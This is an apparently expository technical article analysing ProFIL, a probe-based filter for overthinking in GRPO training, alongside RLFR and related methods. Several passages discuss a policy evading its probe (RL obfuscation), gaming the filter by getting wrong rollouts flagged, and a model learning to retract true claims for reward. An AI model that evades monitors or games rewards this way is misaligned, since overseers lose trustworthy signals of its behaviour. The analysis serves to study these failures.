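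The rule therefore discards useful text or reinforces surplus text, depending on which side of the threshold the rollout's average falls. Two rollouts could begin with the same five steps, and only the one that ended soon enough would get credit for them. The flagged rollout's good steps provide no training signal, but the update doesn't push the policy away from them. This loss matters less if the group contains kept rollouts that solve the problem in a similar way, because their advantages still reinforce that reasoning.

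### Why the scorer is a frozen copy

A network's activations depend on its weights and the text it reads. The frozen copy's weights never change, so the same text always gets the same score, and the policy can lower its score only by writing different text.

If the probe ran on the policy's own activations, the score could also change because the weights had changed. Some of this would be accidental, because training would alter how the policy represents the same sentence and make a probe fitted to the old representation less accurate. The more serious worry is what Parekh calls RL obfuscation, where the policy might keep writing the surplus text while its activations move to a region where the probe gives low scores, so that the measurements improve without any change in behaviour.

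Goodfire argues in a web article on *Features as Rewards* (RLFR) that a frozen copy prevents this because no gradient can flow through the probe into the model under training. That is true, but in methods like GRPO the reward enters the update as a fixed number, so no gradient would flow through a probe on the policy's own activations either. Using a frozen copy also makes the score of a given text independent of the policy's weights, so updates can't drift towards weights that give the same surplus text a lower score.

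This leaves the policy free to evade the probe by phrasing a redundant check so that the frozen copy represents it like ordinary early reasoning. Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the text was natural and readable, and concluded that in their case learning the intended behaviour was easier for the student than evading the probe. They acknowledge that more training could change this.

Another limitation is that the frozen copy's activations can indicate whether the base model has settled on an answer given this text, but the policy may settle earlier or later because it has been trained further on similar problems. The two models are identical at the first update, and the frozen copy can become a worse proxy for the policy as training continues.

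### How RLFR used the same arrangement

Prasad and colleagues also ran RLFR's reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so Parekh's frozen scorer is not a departure from RLFR, although Parekh presents it as one. The methods differ in where the labels come from and how they use the score.

RLFR trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The model writes a long factual answer, and probes locate the individual claims and flag those likely to be false. In a separate context, the model then has to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. The frozen copy reads what the model wrote, and another probe estimates the probability that the retraction or correction succeeded. The reward is this probability after some adjustments.

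Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search produced the labels for these probes, including 489,260 for the correction probe. ProFIL gets its labels from an answer key and the model's own forced answers, which is much cheaper but works only for tasks with an answer key or tests.

The probe's score also has less influence in ProFIL than in RLFR, because it can only take away a reward that the verifier has already given. A rollout with a wrong answer gets no reward, however low its score. In RLFR, a false correction gets a high reward if the probe wrongly gives it a high score. Prasad and colleagues rely partly on the probes' small size to limit this, arguing that a small probe can fit limited data in far fewer ways than a large reward model can.

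The reward trained the intended skill. Over 360 training steps, the share of correctly detected hallucinations that the model properly fixed or retracted rose from about 17% to about 52%, without picking the best of several attempts. Gemini, which had also labelled the training data, judged the corrections. The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, depends heavily on running the probes alongside the finished model. The trained model by itself hallucinated only 10% less. ProFIL doesn't use its probe after training, so it has to achieve its whole effect in this harder setting.

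RLFR also taught the model to abandon true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake, which its designers presumably did not want. Maintaining a claim always earned 0, while a readable and specific correction earned at least 0.1 and a retraction at least 0.065, so the model earned more by backing down even when it was right. These mistaken flags occurred a little more than once per response. The model stood by the wrongly flagged claims about 37% of the time before training and never did afterwards. The verifier protects ProFIL from this problem in final answers, because a rollout that abandons a correct answer loses its reward.

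Prasad and colleagues offer evidence that the student had not learned to disguise its activations. They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempts for each flagged claim, first from the student's activations and then from the frozen copy's. Either way, the chosen attempts corrected the error about 23% of the time and properly retracted it about 32% or 33% of the time. Goodfire takes this as a sign that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The result is encouraging for using the probe as a monitor after training. It doesn't show that scoring the student's own activations during training would have been safe, because no update had rewarded the student for changing them.

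### What the filter costs

On LiveCodeBench, scoring a rollout takes about 319 milliseconds and a policy update step takes 533 milliseconds. Each group has eight rollouts, so scoring a group would take about 2.6 seconds one rollout at a time, and less if they were processed together. The overhead may therefore differ from the 0.6 ratio between the two times. Generating the rollouts also takes time, with or without the filter, and is often the slowest part of this kind of training.

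The frozen copy also needs memory, about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. That is a fifth of the memory on one of the 80-gigabyte H100 processors that Parekh used. Some GRPO set-ups already hold a frozen reference model to limit drift, and if that model is the original base, it could in principle also serve as the frozen copy. RLFR could not share a copy because it replaced its reference model with the current student every 192 steps.

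Parekh's eight training runs took about 480 GPU-hours, or 60 per run on average. Training the probes added about 2 GPU-hours per task, evaluation about 8 per task, and additional experiments about 200 altogether. ProFIL adds no compute after training, because the model then runs without the probe or the frozen copy. For RLFR, Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 if Gemini had checked every intervention with web search.

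## How a filter changes the advantages of the whole group

Under ProFIL, a flagged rollout gets an advantage of zero, but its zero reward still counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation. The filter therefore also changes the advantages of the rollouts it keeps.

### One group of eight

Suppose 4 of 8 rollouts are correct, and the probe flags 2 correct rollouts and 1 wrong one. The filter removes the flagged rollouts, which leaves 2 correct and 3 wrong. Plain GRPO, which would keep all 8, would give each correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

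ProFIL first sets the rewards of the flagged rollouts to 0. This changes only the two flagged correct rollouts, because the flagged wrong one already had a reward of 0. The group now has two rewards of 1 and six of 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A kept correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a kept wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The mask then sets the advantages of the three flagged rollouts to 0.

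The table compares this with plain GRPO and with three other ways of treating the same flags.

| Rule | Kept correct (2) | Flagged correct (2) | Kept wrong (3) | Flagged wrong (1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| ProFIL (statistics over all 8) | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Mask, statistics over the 5 kept | +1.22 | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero reward, no mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
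| Half reward if correct and flagged, no mask | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |

ProFIL gives each kept correct rollout a larger positive advantage than plain GRPO does, and each kept wrong one a negative advantage closer to zero. Both changes come from flagging the two correct rollouts, since flagging the wrong one does not change the mean or standard deviation. The negative advantages add up to −4 under plain GRPO but only −1.73 under ProFIL. So when a model partly solves a problem and pads its correct solutions, the filter also reduces the penalty on its wrong answers to that problem.

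The advantages no longer sum to zero because the mask removes three entries that would each have been −0.58. In general, if n of K rollouts are correct and kept, and f are flagged, the remaining advantages sum to f × √(n/(K − n)).

Parekh describes computing the mean and deviation over only the kept rollouts as an equivalent alternative, but the two rules give different updates for this group. When the statistics include all 8 rollouts, a kept correct rollout gets three times the weight of a kept wrong one (1.73 against 0.58). When they include only the 5 kept rollouts, the ratio is 1.5 (1.22 against 0.82). Because the ratios differ, changing the learning rate can't make the two rules equivalent.

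If a flagged correct rollout and a kept correct rollout start with the same five steps, then without the mask those steps get an advantage of −0.58 in the flagged rollout and +1.73 in the kept one.

Giving flagged correct rollouts half the reward ranks the group more sensibly. Unpadded solutions get the highest advantages, padded ones get advantages slightly above zero, and wrong answers get the lowest. However, the effect of the discount depends on the rest of the group. If the probe had flagged all four correct rollouts, the rewards would be four values of 0.5 and four of 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.25. The advantages would be +1 and −1, as in plain GRPO, so the discount would have no effect.

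### Scarcer correct rollouts get more weight

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that explains the increase from +1 to +1.73. In a group with n₊ correct and n₋ wrong rollouts, GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of √(n₋/n₊) and each wrong one −√(n₊/n₋), so the advantages depend only on the counts. A single correct rollout among 16 gets 3.87, while a correct one in an evenly split group gets 1.

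To compute advantages for the rollouts it keeps, ProFIL sets n₊ to the number of correct rollouts that survive the filter and n₋ to the number of all other rollouts in the group, including the padded correct solutions. In the example, each surviving correct rollout gets an advantage of √(6/2) = 1.73. If only one had survived, its advantage would have been √7 = 2.65.

Wang and colleagues worry about this weighting because a lucky guess gets the same weight as a correct answer reached by reasoning. On a question with four options, random guessing gets 4 of 16 rollouts right on average. A group with only one correct rollout has done worse than guessing, yet that rollout gets a weight of 3.87. They didn't study filters, but the same concern applies to ProFIL on multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU-Redux. When the filter flags some of the correct rollouts, it increases the weight of the other correct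 ones, including any lucky guesses among them.

Their proposed replacement, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout the same advantage c and every wrong one −c × n₊/n₋, so that the two sides cancel. They also tested versions without that balance, which gives some evidence on whether a sum other than zero does harm. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and averaged its scores on eight maths tests:

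| Advantage rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.24 |
| Same size for both, no balancing | 35.09 |
| Fixed +2.5 for correct, −1 for wrong | 35.05 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 |

Balancing added about 1.5 points, but both unbalanced rules still did slightly better than GRPO. Wang and colleagues attribute a drop on MATH-500, from 56.6 under GRPO to 51.8 with equal sizes, to the missing balance. Restoring the balance raised the score only to 53.6, so something else probably caused most of the drop. These are also best-checkpoint scores from a very small model. ProFIL's surplus of +1.73 may reduce accuracy a little, but this experiment gives no strong reason to think so.

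### What the filtered update maximises

Unlike the sum of the advantages, a simplified version of the update shows which behaviour the update favours. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses GRPO by writing the advantage as the reward minus a baseline b, without dividing by the standard deviation. The same simplification works for ProFIL if b is also treated as a fixed number.

Let r be the verifier's reward for a rollout y, and let m be 1 if the filter keeps the rollout and 0 if it flags it. ProFIL's advantage is then

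A = m × (r − b) = m r − b m

Leaving out clipping, the policy π moves in the direction E[A ∇log π(y)], where E is the average over rollouts that the policy writes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. For any quantity f(y) that depends only on the text of the rollout,

E[f(y) ∇log π(y)] = ∇E[f(y)]

because π ∇log π = ∇π. Here m does depend only on the text, because a frozen copy of the base model does the scoring. Setting f = m r − b m gives

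update direction = ∇( E[m r] − b P(m = 1) )

E[m r] is the chance that a rollout is both correct and kept, which the filter is meant to increase. The other term subtracts b for every kept rollout, right or wrong. In plain GRPO, m is always 1, so the objective is E[r] − b, and the baseline b is a constant that has no effect on the gradient. With the mask, the baseline does affect the gradient, because it is subtracted only for kept rollouts.

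| Outcome | Value to the policy | With b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and kept | 1 − b | +0.75 |
| Flagged, correct or wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and kept | −b | −0.25 |

A wrong rollout therefore does better if the filter flags it. Consider a policy whose rollouts split in the same proportions as the group of eight: 25% correct and kept, 25% correct and flagged, 37.5% wrong and kept, and 12.5% wrong and flagged. With b = 0.25, its objective is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.094. If the policy changed its wrong rollouts so that the probe flagged all of them, the objective would double to 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.188, although the policy would still solve only half the problems. If it instead made the intended change and stopped padding its correct solutions, so that the filter kept all of them, the objective would rise more, to 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.281, but the policy could also make both changes.

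This incentive remains when the statistics are computed over only the kept rollouts, even though the advantages then sum to zero. The baseline b is then the accuracy among kept rollouts, and the update direction is proportional to the gradient of that accuracy. A policy can raise this accuracy by solving more problems or by getting its failures flagged. Zeroing the reward without a mask removes the incentive, because a wrong rollout gets the same reward whether or not it is flagged, but it also penalises padded correct solutions as if they were wrong.

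A narrower mask would avoid both problems. If the mask applied only to correct rollouts, the flagged correct rollouts in the group of eight would still get an advantage of 0, but all four wrong ones would get −0.58, whether or not they were flagged.

How strong the incentive is in practice depends on what the derivation leaves out:

- In GRPO, b is the group's mean reward, which varies from group to group. If no correct rollout survives the filter, b is zero and so is the incentive. The effect therefore needs problems that the policy solves some of the time.
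- Dividing by the deviation rescales all the advantages in a group together. Kept wrong rollouts stay below zero and flagged ones stay at zero, as in the example.
- Clipping, reuse of older rollouts and a penalty for drifting from a reference model all limit how far the policy moves.
- The policy has to be able to write wrong rollouts that the probe flags. Most steps of a wrong chain carried the label 0 when Parekh trained the probe, so a perfect probe would rarely flag one. An imperfect probe might still react to a confident recap of a wrong conclusion.

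Logging the shares of wrong and correct rollouts that the filter flags during training would help show whether the incentive matters. If the filter only trains the model to stop, both shares should fall or stay low. If the incentive matters, the share among wrong rollouts should rise, or fall much more slowly than the share among correct ones. The overall share of flagged rollouts could hide this, because a fall among correct rollouts can offset a rise among wrong ones. Parekh's ratio of post-commitment steps would also miss most of it, because the ratio is zero by convention for any chain that never yields the correct answer. Parekh has released rollouts and probe weights for all four tasks, so others could at least compare the two shares for the finished models.

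### Groups whose rewards are all the same

A group in which every rollout is correct produces no update in plain GRPO, but it can produce one with ProFIL. If the probe flags 2 of 8 correct rollouts, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each of the six kept rollouts gets an advantage of +0.58 and the flagged ones get 0. The advantage of each kept rollout grows as more are flagged, from +0.38 with one flagged to +1 with four and +2.65 with seven. If the mean and standard deviation were computed over only the kept rollouts, all of these advantages would be zero, because every kept reward is 1.

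When every answer in a group is correct, r is always 1, so the simplified objective reduces to (1 − b) P(m = 1). The update makes kept rollouts more likely, with no wrong answers to interfere. This could account for much of the filter's effect on easy tasks, where many groups are entirely correct.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested a related way of getting a signal out of such groups. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 4,300 maths problems, chosen because the untrained model had solved each one in all eight attempts. In one condition, which they call zero-padding, they added k imaginary rollouts with a reward of 0 to the calculation. For G correct rollouts, each then gets an advantage of

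A₊ = √( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

This is close to √(k/G). The extra factor appears because they divide by one less than the number of entries when computing the standard deviation. ProFIL's flagged rollouts have the same effect on the kept ones in an all-correct group. With 6 kept and 2 flagged, each kept rollout gets an advantage of √(2/6), which is the +0.58 above.

The results were mixed. On average over eight benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 after plain GRPO, 29.2 with k = 2 and 30.7 with k = 3. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.7 after plain GRPO, but between 32.4 and 36.6 with the five values of k tested. Three of those five scores were below the untrained model's 35.8.

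The identity in the derivation suggests why padding adds so little. If every rollout gets the same advantage, f(y) is a constant, its average has no gradient, and the expected update is zero. The actual update is then mostly noise from sampling the rollouts, and a larger k amplifies it. ProFIL distinguishes between the rollouts, so its update has a direction, but how useful that direction is depends on the probe. If the probe flagged rollouts at random, ProFIL would behave much like zero-padding.

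Yang and colleagues also tested real wrong rollouts in place of imaginary ones, and two of the tests are relevant to the mask. When the model itself wrote wrong solutions on request, the average scores rose to 31.5 and 41.2. When they replaced only the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, the averages fell to 27.7 and 33.4, below the untrained models. On MATH-500, the larger model dropped to 54.2, compared with 70.6 after plain GRPO. In that condition, training pushed the model away from reasoning that had solved the problem. Zeroing a flagged rollout's reward without masking it would do something similar. The comparison isn't exact, because the edited solutions ended in an answer that contradicted their reasoning, but it supports Parekh's decision to zero the advantage as well.

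In the opposite edge case, the probe flags every correct rollout in a group, so all eight filtered rewards and advantages are zero. This does the most harm on hard problems. If one rollout in eight is correct, plain GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If the probe flags the correct rollout, the model learns nothing from the group, not even to avoid the seven wrong answers.

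### Phantom advantages

A group in which every rollout is wrong gives no signal under ProFIL, however many rollouts the probe flags, because all the rewards are zero both before and after filtering. Subtracting a penalty from the reward would produce a signal. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.1 from the reward of every flagged rollout, right or wrong. If all 8 rollouts in a group are wrong and 2 are flagged, the rewards are six values of 0 and two of −0.1, with a mean of −0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043. The flagged rollouts get advantages of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, so the update makes six wrong answers more likely. A penalty of 0.001 would give almost exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size.

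Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, calls these phantom advantages and shows how much damage they can do. Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with a length penalty in the reward:

reward = outcome − λ × min(length/512, 1)

The outcome is 1 or 0, the length is in characters, and λ was 0.3 in the main runs. Among wrong answers, the shortest gets the highest reward. Yu compared three rules for when to ignore a whole group of rollouts, with four 40-step runs per rule. The model started at about 71.5% accuracy.

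| Groups ignored | Accuracy after 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| Those with equal penalised rewards | 4.0% |
| Those with all outcomes correct or all wrong | 75.4% |

In the two collapsing conditions, responses shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Ignoring groups with equal penalised rewards hardly helped. Wrong answers of different lengths have different penalised rewards, so the groups with only wrong answers were not removed. At first, this rule removed only about 2 of the 32 groups in each batch, while the rule based on outcomes removed 16 to 24. In single runs on MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy fell to zero in both collapsing conditions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one.

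Yu found no such damage after reversing the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, or after rewarding wrong answers for using the expected format. Accuracy stayed at about 74% or higher under all three rules, though these were single runs of 40 steps. Yu suggests that shaping is most dangerous when the easiest way to score better destroys the answer, as extreme shortening does. A penalty on post-commitment text also favours shorter chains, so it may be closer to the dangerous kind. Parekh's comparison run on LiveCodeBench used a length penalty of the same form as Yu's reward, but its chains ended up only about 8% shorter than those of ordinary training, so it didn't collapse in this way.

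Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also prevented the collapse. Yu tested Dr. GRPO, a variant proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that only subtracts the group mean. On GSM8K, its accuracy was between 71.8% and 74.7% under all three rules. In an all-wrong group with penalised rewards between −0.30 and −0.05, for example, dividing by the standard deviation stretches the advantages to about ±1.4, as large as those in a group with both correct and wrong answers. Without the division, they stay within about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a mixed group. Wrong answers with smaller penalties still get a positive advantage, but a small one.

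Garg and colleagues address the sign of the advantage instead. They trained models to judge which of two candidate solutions was correct, with graded rewards from −2 to 1. In one early batch, 18% of rollouts had failed but got a positive advantage because their group's mean reward was even lower. In one case, a failed rollout with a reward of −1 got an advantage of +0.125 because the group mean was −1.125. Their method, CoRPO, keeps the baseline at or above a fixed threshold for correctness, so no failed rollout can get a positive advantage.

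ProFIL doesn't need this protection, since its wrong rollouts have the lowest reward and can never be above the mean. Raising the baseline would also strengthen ProFIL's side effect. With b at 0.5 instead of 0.25, a kept wrong rollout would count as −0.5 in the simplified objective, while a flagged one would still count as 0.

Yu's advice to judge groups by their outcomes needs a change if a developer combines it with ProFIL. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and samples new prompts to fill the batch. In Yu's test on its standard implementation, judging groups by accuracy required a second round of sampling in 29 of 40 steps and ended at 76.3%, while judging them by the penalised reward never required a second round and ended at 16.0%. With ProFIL, however, judging by accuracy would discard the all-correct groups, where the filter has its cleanest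 effect. It would also keep groups whose correct rollouts are all flagged, even though those groups contribute nothing. Keeping only groups in which the filtered reward r̃ varies would solve both problems. This is safe for ProFIL because r̃ is always 0 for a wrong rollout, so an all-wrong group can never pass.

### Choosing the threshold

Parekh set the threshold τ to 0.2 on LiveCodeBench and 0.5 on the other three tasks. Correct solutions are rare on LiveCodeBench, so Parekh intended the lower value to keep the filter from removing the few correct rollouts in each group.

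A lower threshold flags more rollouts, because the filter flags any rollout whose average score is at or above τ. With average scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 flags one rollout and a threshold of 0.2 flags three. Protecting scarce correct rollouts is therefore not a reason to prefer 0.2, though there may be other reasons, such as wanting a stricter filter on a task with a lot of surplus text.

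On LiveCodeBench, Parekh divided the ordinarily trained model's rollouts into thirds by how much of the text came after commitment. The third with the most such text was right about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the third with the least. A stricter filter may therefore tend to remove correct rollouts faster than wrong ones.

Parekh also proposed a schedule that sets the threshold automatically from r̄, a running average of the group reward:

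τ = 0.2 + 0.3 × clip( (r̄ − 0.1)/0.3, 0, 1 )

The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. For average rewards between 0.1 and 0.4, τ is r̄ + 0.1. Below that range, τ stays at 0.2, and above it, τ stays at 0.5.

The schedule has the same error. Parekh describes the filter as becoming more aggressive as τ rises, but the simulation shows the opposite. Parekh applied the schedule after the fact to three saved LiveCodeBench checkpoints, using each one's accuracy in place of the average reward:

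| Training step | Accuracy | Adaptive τ | Flagged at adaptive τ | Flagged at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 11% | 0.21 | at least 59% | 59% |
| 440 | 18% | 0.28 | 21% | 13% |

Any rollout flagged at a threshold of 0.5 is also flagged at 0.21, so the lower threshold flags at least as many rollouts. At step 440, it flags 21% of rollouts, while 0.5 would flag 13%.

A rough calculation shows how many groups the filter could leave without a training signal at step 320. If every problem had an 11% chance of being solved in each rollout, 39% of groups of eight would contain no correct rollout (0.89⁸) and would give plain GRPO no signal. If the filter also flagged 59% of the correct rollouts, only 4.5% of rollouts would be both correct and kept, and the share of groups without a signal would rise to 69%. The true share would probably be higher, because real problems vary in difficulty and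 the filter seems to flag a larger share of correct rollouts than of wrong ones.

Parekh tests the schedule only in this simulation and leaves a training run with it to future work. To protect scarce correct rollouts, the schedule would have to be reversed, so that τ rises as the average reward falls.

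## Penalising the later steps instead of dropping the rollout

ProFIL removes all credit from a flagged rollout, including credit for the steps that solved the problem. Several other methods keep the rollout but reduce its credit. Some lower the reward, which affects every token equally, while others lower the advantage of only the later steps.

### One rollout under four rules

Suppose a correct rollout has ten steps of equal length and its commitment point is at step 6, so steps 7 to 10 are surplus. It belongs to a group of eight rollouts. Three of the others are also correct and stop as soon as they reach the answer, and the remaining four are wrong.

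| Rule | Advantage of steps 1–6 | Advantage of steps 7–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +1 | +1 |
| Whole-rollout filter, if it flags the rollout | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by 0.6 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Mask on steps 7–10 | +1 | 0 |
| Negative advantage on steps 7–10 | +1 | −0.5 |

With a perfect probe, this rollout would score 0.4, so ProFIL would flag it at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5.

In the scaled-reward row, 0.6 is the share of the text up to the end of step 6. The group's rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.6 and four zeros, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.466. The surplus steps still become more likely, but the three rollouts that stopped on time get a larger advantage of +1.18. The outcome depends heavily on the group. If the other seven rollouts were all correct and had no surplus text, the padded rollout would get an advantage of −2.65 on every step, and the update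 would discourage the reasoning that solved the problem. Multiplying its reward by 0.99 instead of 0.6 would give the same −2.65, as with the tiny penalty in the previous section.

The mask and the negative advantage (−0.5, an arbitrary choice) both leave the credit for the first six steps unchanged. They differ in their effect after step 6, when the model either closes its reasoning or begins step 7. Suppose it closes only 2% of the time. Even if all eight rollouts in a group reached this point, only 15% of groups would contain one that stopped there. In the other 85%, a mask gives the surplus steps no credit but doesn't favour any alternative, so the model may keep writing them. A negative advantage lowers the probability of beginning step 7 in every padded rollout. The change is small at first, because the gradient is small for a token that the model is almost certain to write.

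Masked text can still change during training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) required a model to write filler tokens before giving the product of two four-digit numbers, and applied an advantage only to the tokens from the answer onwards. The model still found useful filler, which the paper attributes to the filler's effect on the probability of the answer tokens. Masked surplus steps could change in the same indirect way, but the model would not necessarily learn to stop sooner.

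A negative advantage is riskier than a mask. If the penalised span includes the marker that closes the reasoning, the update makes closing less likely too, so a developer should exempt that marker. A misplaced boundary also does more harm, because the update then discourages steps the model needed. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the sentence where a chain first gives its answer. It chose exactly the right sentence in 66.4% of 500 hand-checked cases and came close in most of the others, but it was further off in about 7% of all cases.

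Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, reduce the later steps' advantage without making it negative. A second model finds the first sentence that derives the correct answer. In a correct rollout, they then multiply the advantage of the reasoning after that sentence by

f = 1 − β(1 − e^(−βK))

where β is 0.5 and K is the number of redundant steps, estimated from phrases that start an alternative approach and words that signal self-reflection. With K = 4, steps 7 to 10 would get 0.57 of the rollout's advantage. However large K becomes, f stays above 0.5. Tan and colleagues also clip advantages so that a correct rollout's is always positive, which means that its surplus text always gets some positive credit. It becomes less likely only because other rollouts get more credit for stopping.

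With this method, a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model reaches 69.2% accuracy using about 4,800 tokens, compared with 69.6% using about 7,440 tokens for plain GRPO. These are unweighted averages over four maths test sets. The method also adds a length penalty to the reward, so the results don't show how much f contributed.

### Scaling the reward of correct answers

Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, separate repetition before the answer from text after it. They split each response at the first sentence that states the correct answer, which can come well after the point where forced answering would first succeed. If the final answer is correct, the reward is

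R = R_acc × p_int × p_ext

where R_acc is 1. If the final answer is wrong, R is 0.

The factor for later text is p_ext = T_fcs / T_total, where T_fcs is the number of tokens up to and including the split and T_total is the length of the whole response. (The paper also writes the factor as 1 − T_fcs/T_total, which must be a slip, because that would give a response that stops at the answer a reward of zero.)

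Repetition before the answer is harder to measure. Zhen and colleagues slide a window over the sentences of the first correct solution, convert the text in each window into a vector with an embedding model, and average the cosine similarity between neighbouring windows. A high average suggests that the text is going over the same ground. Some similarity is normal in coherent reasoning, so the factor has a soft threshold:

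p_int = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.7)))

Here s is the average similarity. At s = 0.5 the factor is 0.98, at 0.7 it is 0.5, and at 0.8 it is 0.12.

Restricting the penalty to correct answers prevents the model from earning reward with short, wrong reasoning. It also avoids the phantom advantages described in the previous section, because the responses in a group all score zero if they are all wrong. However, it leaves surplus text in wrong responses unpenalised. Chang and colleagues found that text after the first appearance of the model's own answer made up 42.5% of the reasoning in incorrect responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 39.8% in correct ones. They therefore define the surplus by when the answer becomes stable, whether or not it is correct.

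The discount shouldn't remove the whole reward. *ExpThink* (2026) compared different rewards for correct but verbose answers on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A reward of 0 made these answers worth no more than wrong ones, and the model learned to write very short, less accurate responses. A reward of 0.3 restored some of the accuracy, and 0.5 gave the best balance between accuracy and length. ProFIL's mask guards against the problem seen with a reward of 0.

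Zhen and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models with GRPO on maths problems with numerical answers of at least two digits, which are easier to locate reliably in the text. The results were:

| Model and test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 84.1% | 84.9% | 1,555 | 513 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 82.2% | 83.8% | 3,549 | 1,505 |
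| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 34.0% | 8,681 | 6,077 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 90.9% | 844 | 318 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 91.2% | 89.8% | 2,836 | 1,200 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 52.3% | 53.2% | 7,241 | 5,025 |

This comparison has no plain GRPO run, so the accuracy gains could come from the extra training rather than the penalties. Shorter reasoning can also raise accuracy just by fitting within the token limit. When Chang and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, 23.2% of the truncated responses already contained the correct answer.

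With only the penalty on later text, responses became shorter early in training and then grew again. The factor p_ext is the fraction of tokens that come before the answer, so a model can raise it by writing more before the answer. With 600 tokens before the answer and 400 after, the factor is 0.6. Padding the first part to 1,600 tokens raises it to 0.8, even though the 400 later tokens remain. Adding the repetition penalty stopped responses from growing again.

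In another ablation, Zhen and colleagues applied the penalties in sequence to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. The penalty on text after the answer reduced that text to 9% of the response and left accuracy nearly unchanged on all three test sets. When they added the penalty on repetition, accuracy fell as similarity fell, most of all on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Parekh also used, showed a similar pattern. This is fairly good evidence that text after the answer is safer to remove than repetition. Testing the reverse order as well would have made the evidence stronger, because the repetition penalty always acted on a model that the first penalty had already compressed.

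### Giving each step its own score

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, don't look for a commitment point at all. Their method, SWAP, cuts the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measures how much each one helps. After step k, they compute ℓ_k, the model's average log-probability per token for the correct answer. The progress score is the improvement on the best earlier value:

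Δ_k = max(0, ℓ_k − max_(j<k) ℓ_j)

Suppose the log-probability is −4 before any reasoning, then −2, −3 and −1.5 after steps 1, 2 and 3. The progress scores are 2, 0 and 0.5. Step 3 raises the log-probability by 1.5, but its score is only 0.5 because the previous best was −2. A model therefore gets little credit for regaining a correct answer it had lost.

A length penalty applies if the rollout's length L is above L_target, the median length of the group's correct responses. The total penalty is P = λ(L − L_target)/L_target, with λ = 1, so a response of 6,000 tokens against a median of 4,000 has P = 0.5. SWAP divides P among the steps with weights w_k that add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−g_k/τ). Here g_k = ℓ_k − ℓ_(k−1) is the step's own gain, and τ controls how sharply the penalty concentrates on steps with little gain. This protects a repair somewhat, because regaining the answer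 gives a large g_k. The score for the step is

r_k = Δ_k − P × w_k

SWAP normalises these scores over the steps of the group's correct rollouts. It then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, as the step-scoring variant in *DeepSeekMath* does. In correct rollouts, SWAP adds 0.3 times this sum to the usual group-relative advantage. Wrong rollouts get only the group-relative advantage.

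In the ten-step rollout, suppose that only step 6 raises the log-probability, that the other nine steps have equal scores, and that the group's other correct rollouts have the same mix. The normalised score is +3 for step 6 and −1/3 for every other step. If half the group is correct, the final advantages are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
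| Advantage | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Credit rises towards the useful step and drops right after it. Step 7 gets the least credit because starting it leads to all four surplus steps. If every rollout in the group were correct, the group-relative part would be zero, and credit would range from −0.4 at step 7 to −0.1 at step 10, while none of the first six steps would get negative credit. SWAP therefore penalises surplus steps on problems that the model always solves, and mostly gives them less credit on harder ones.

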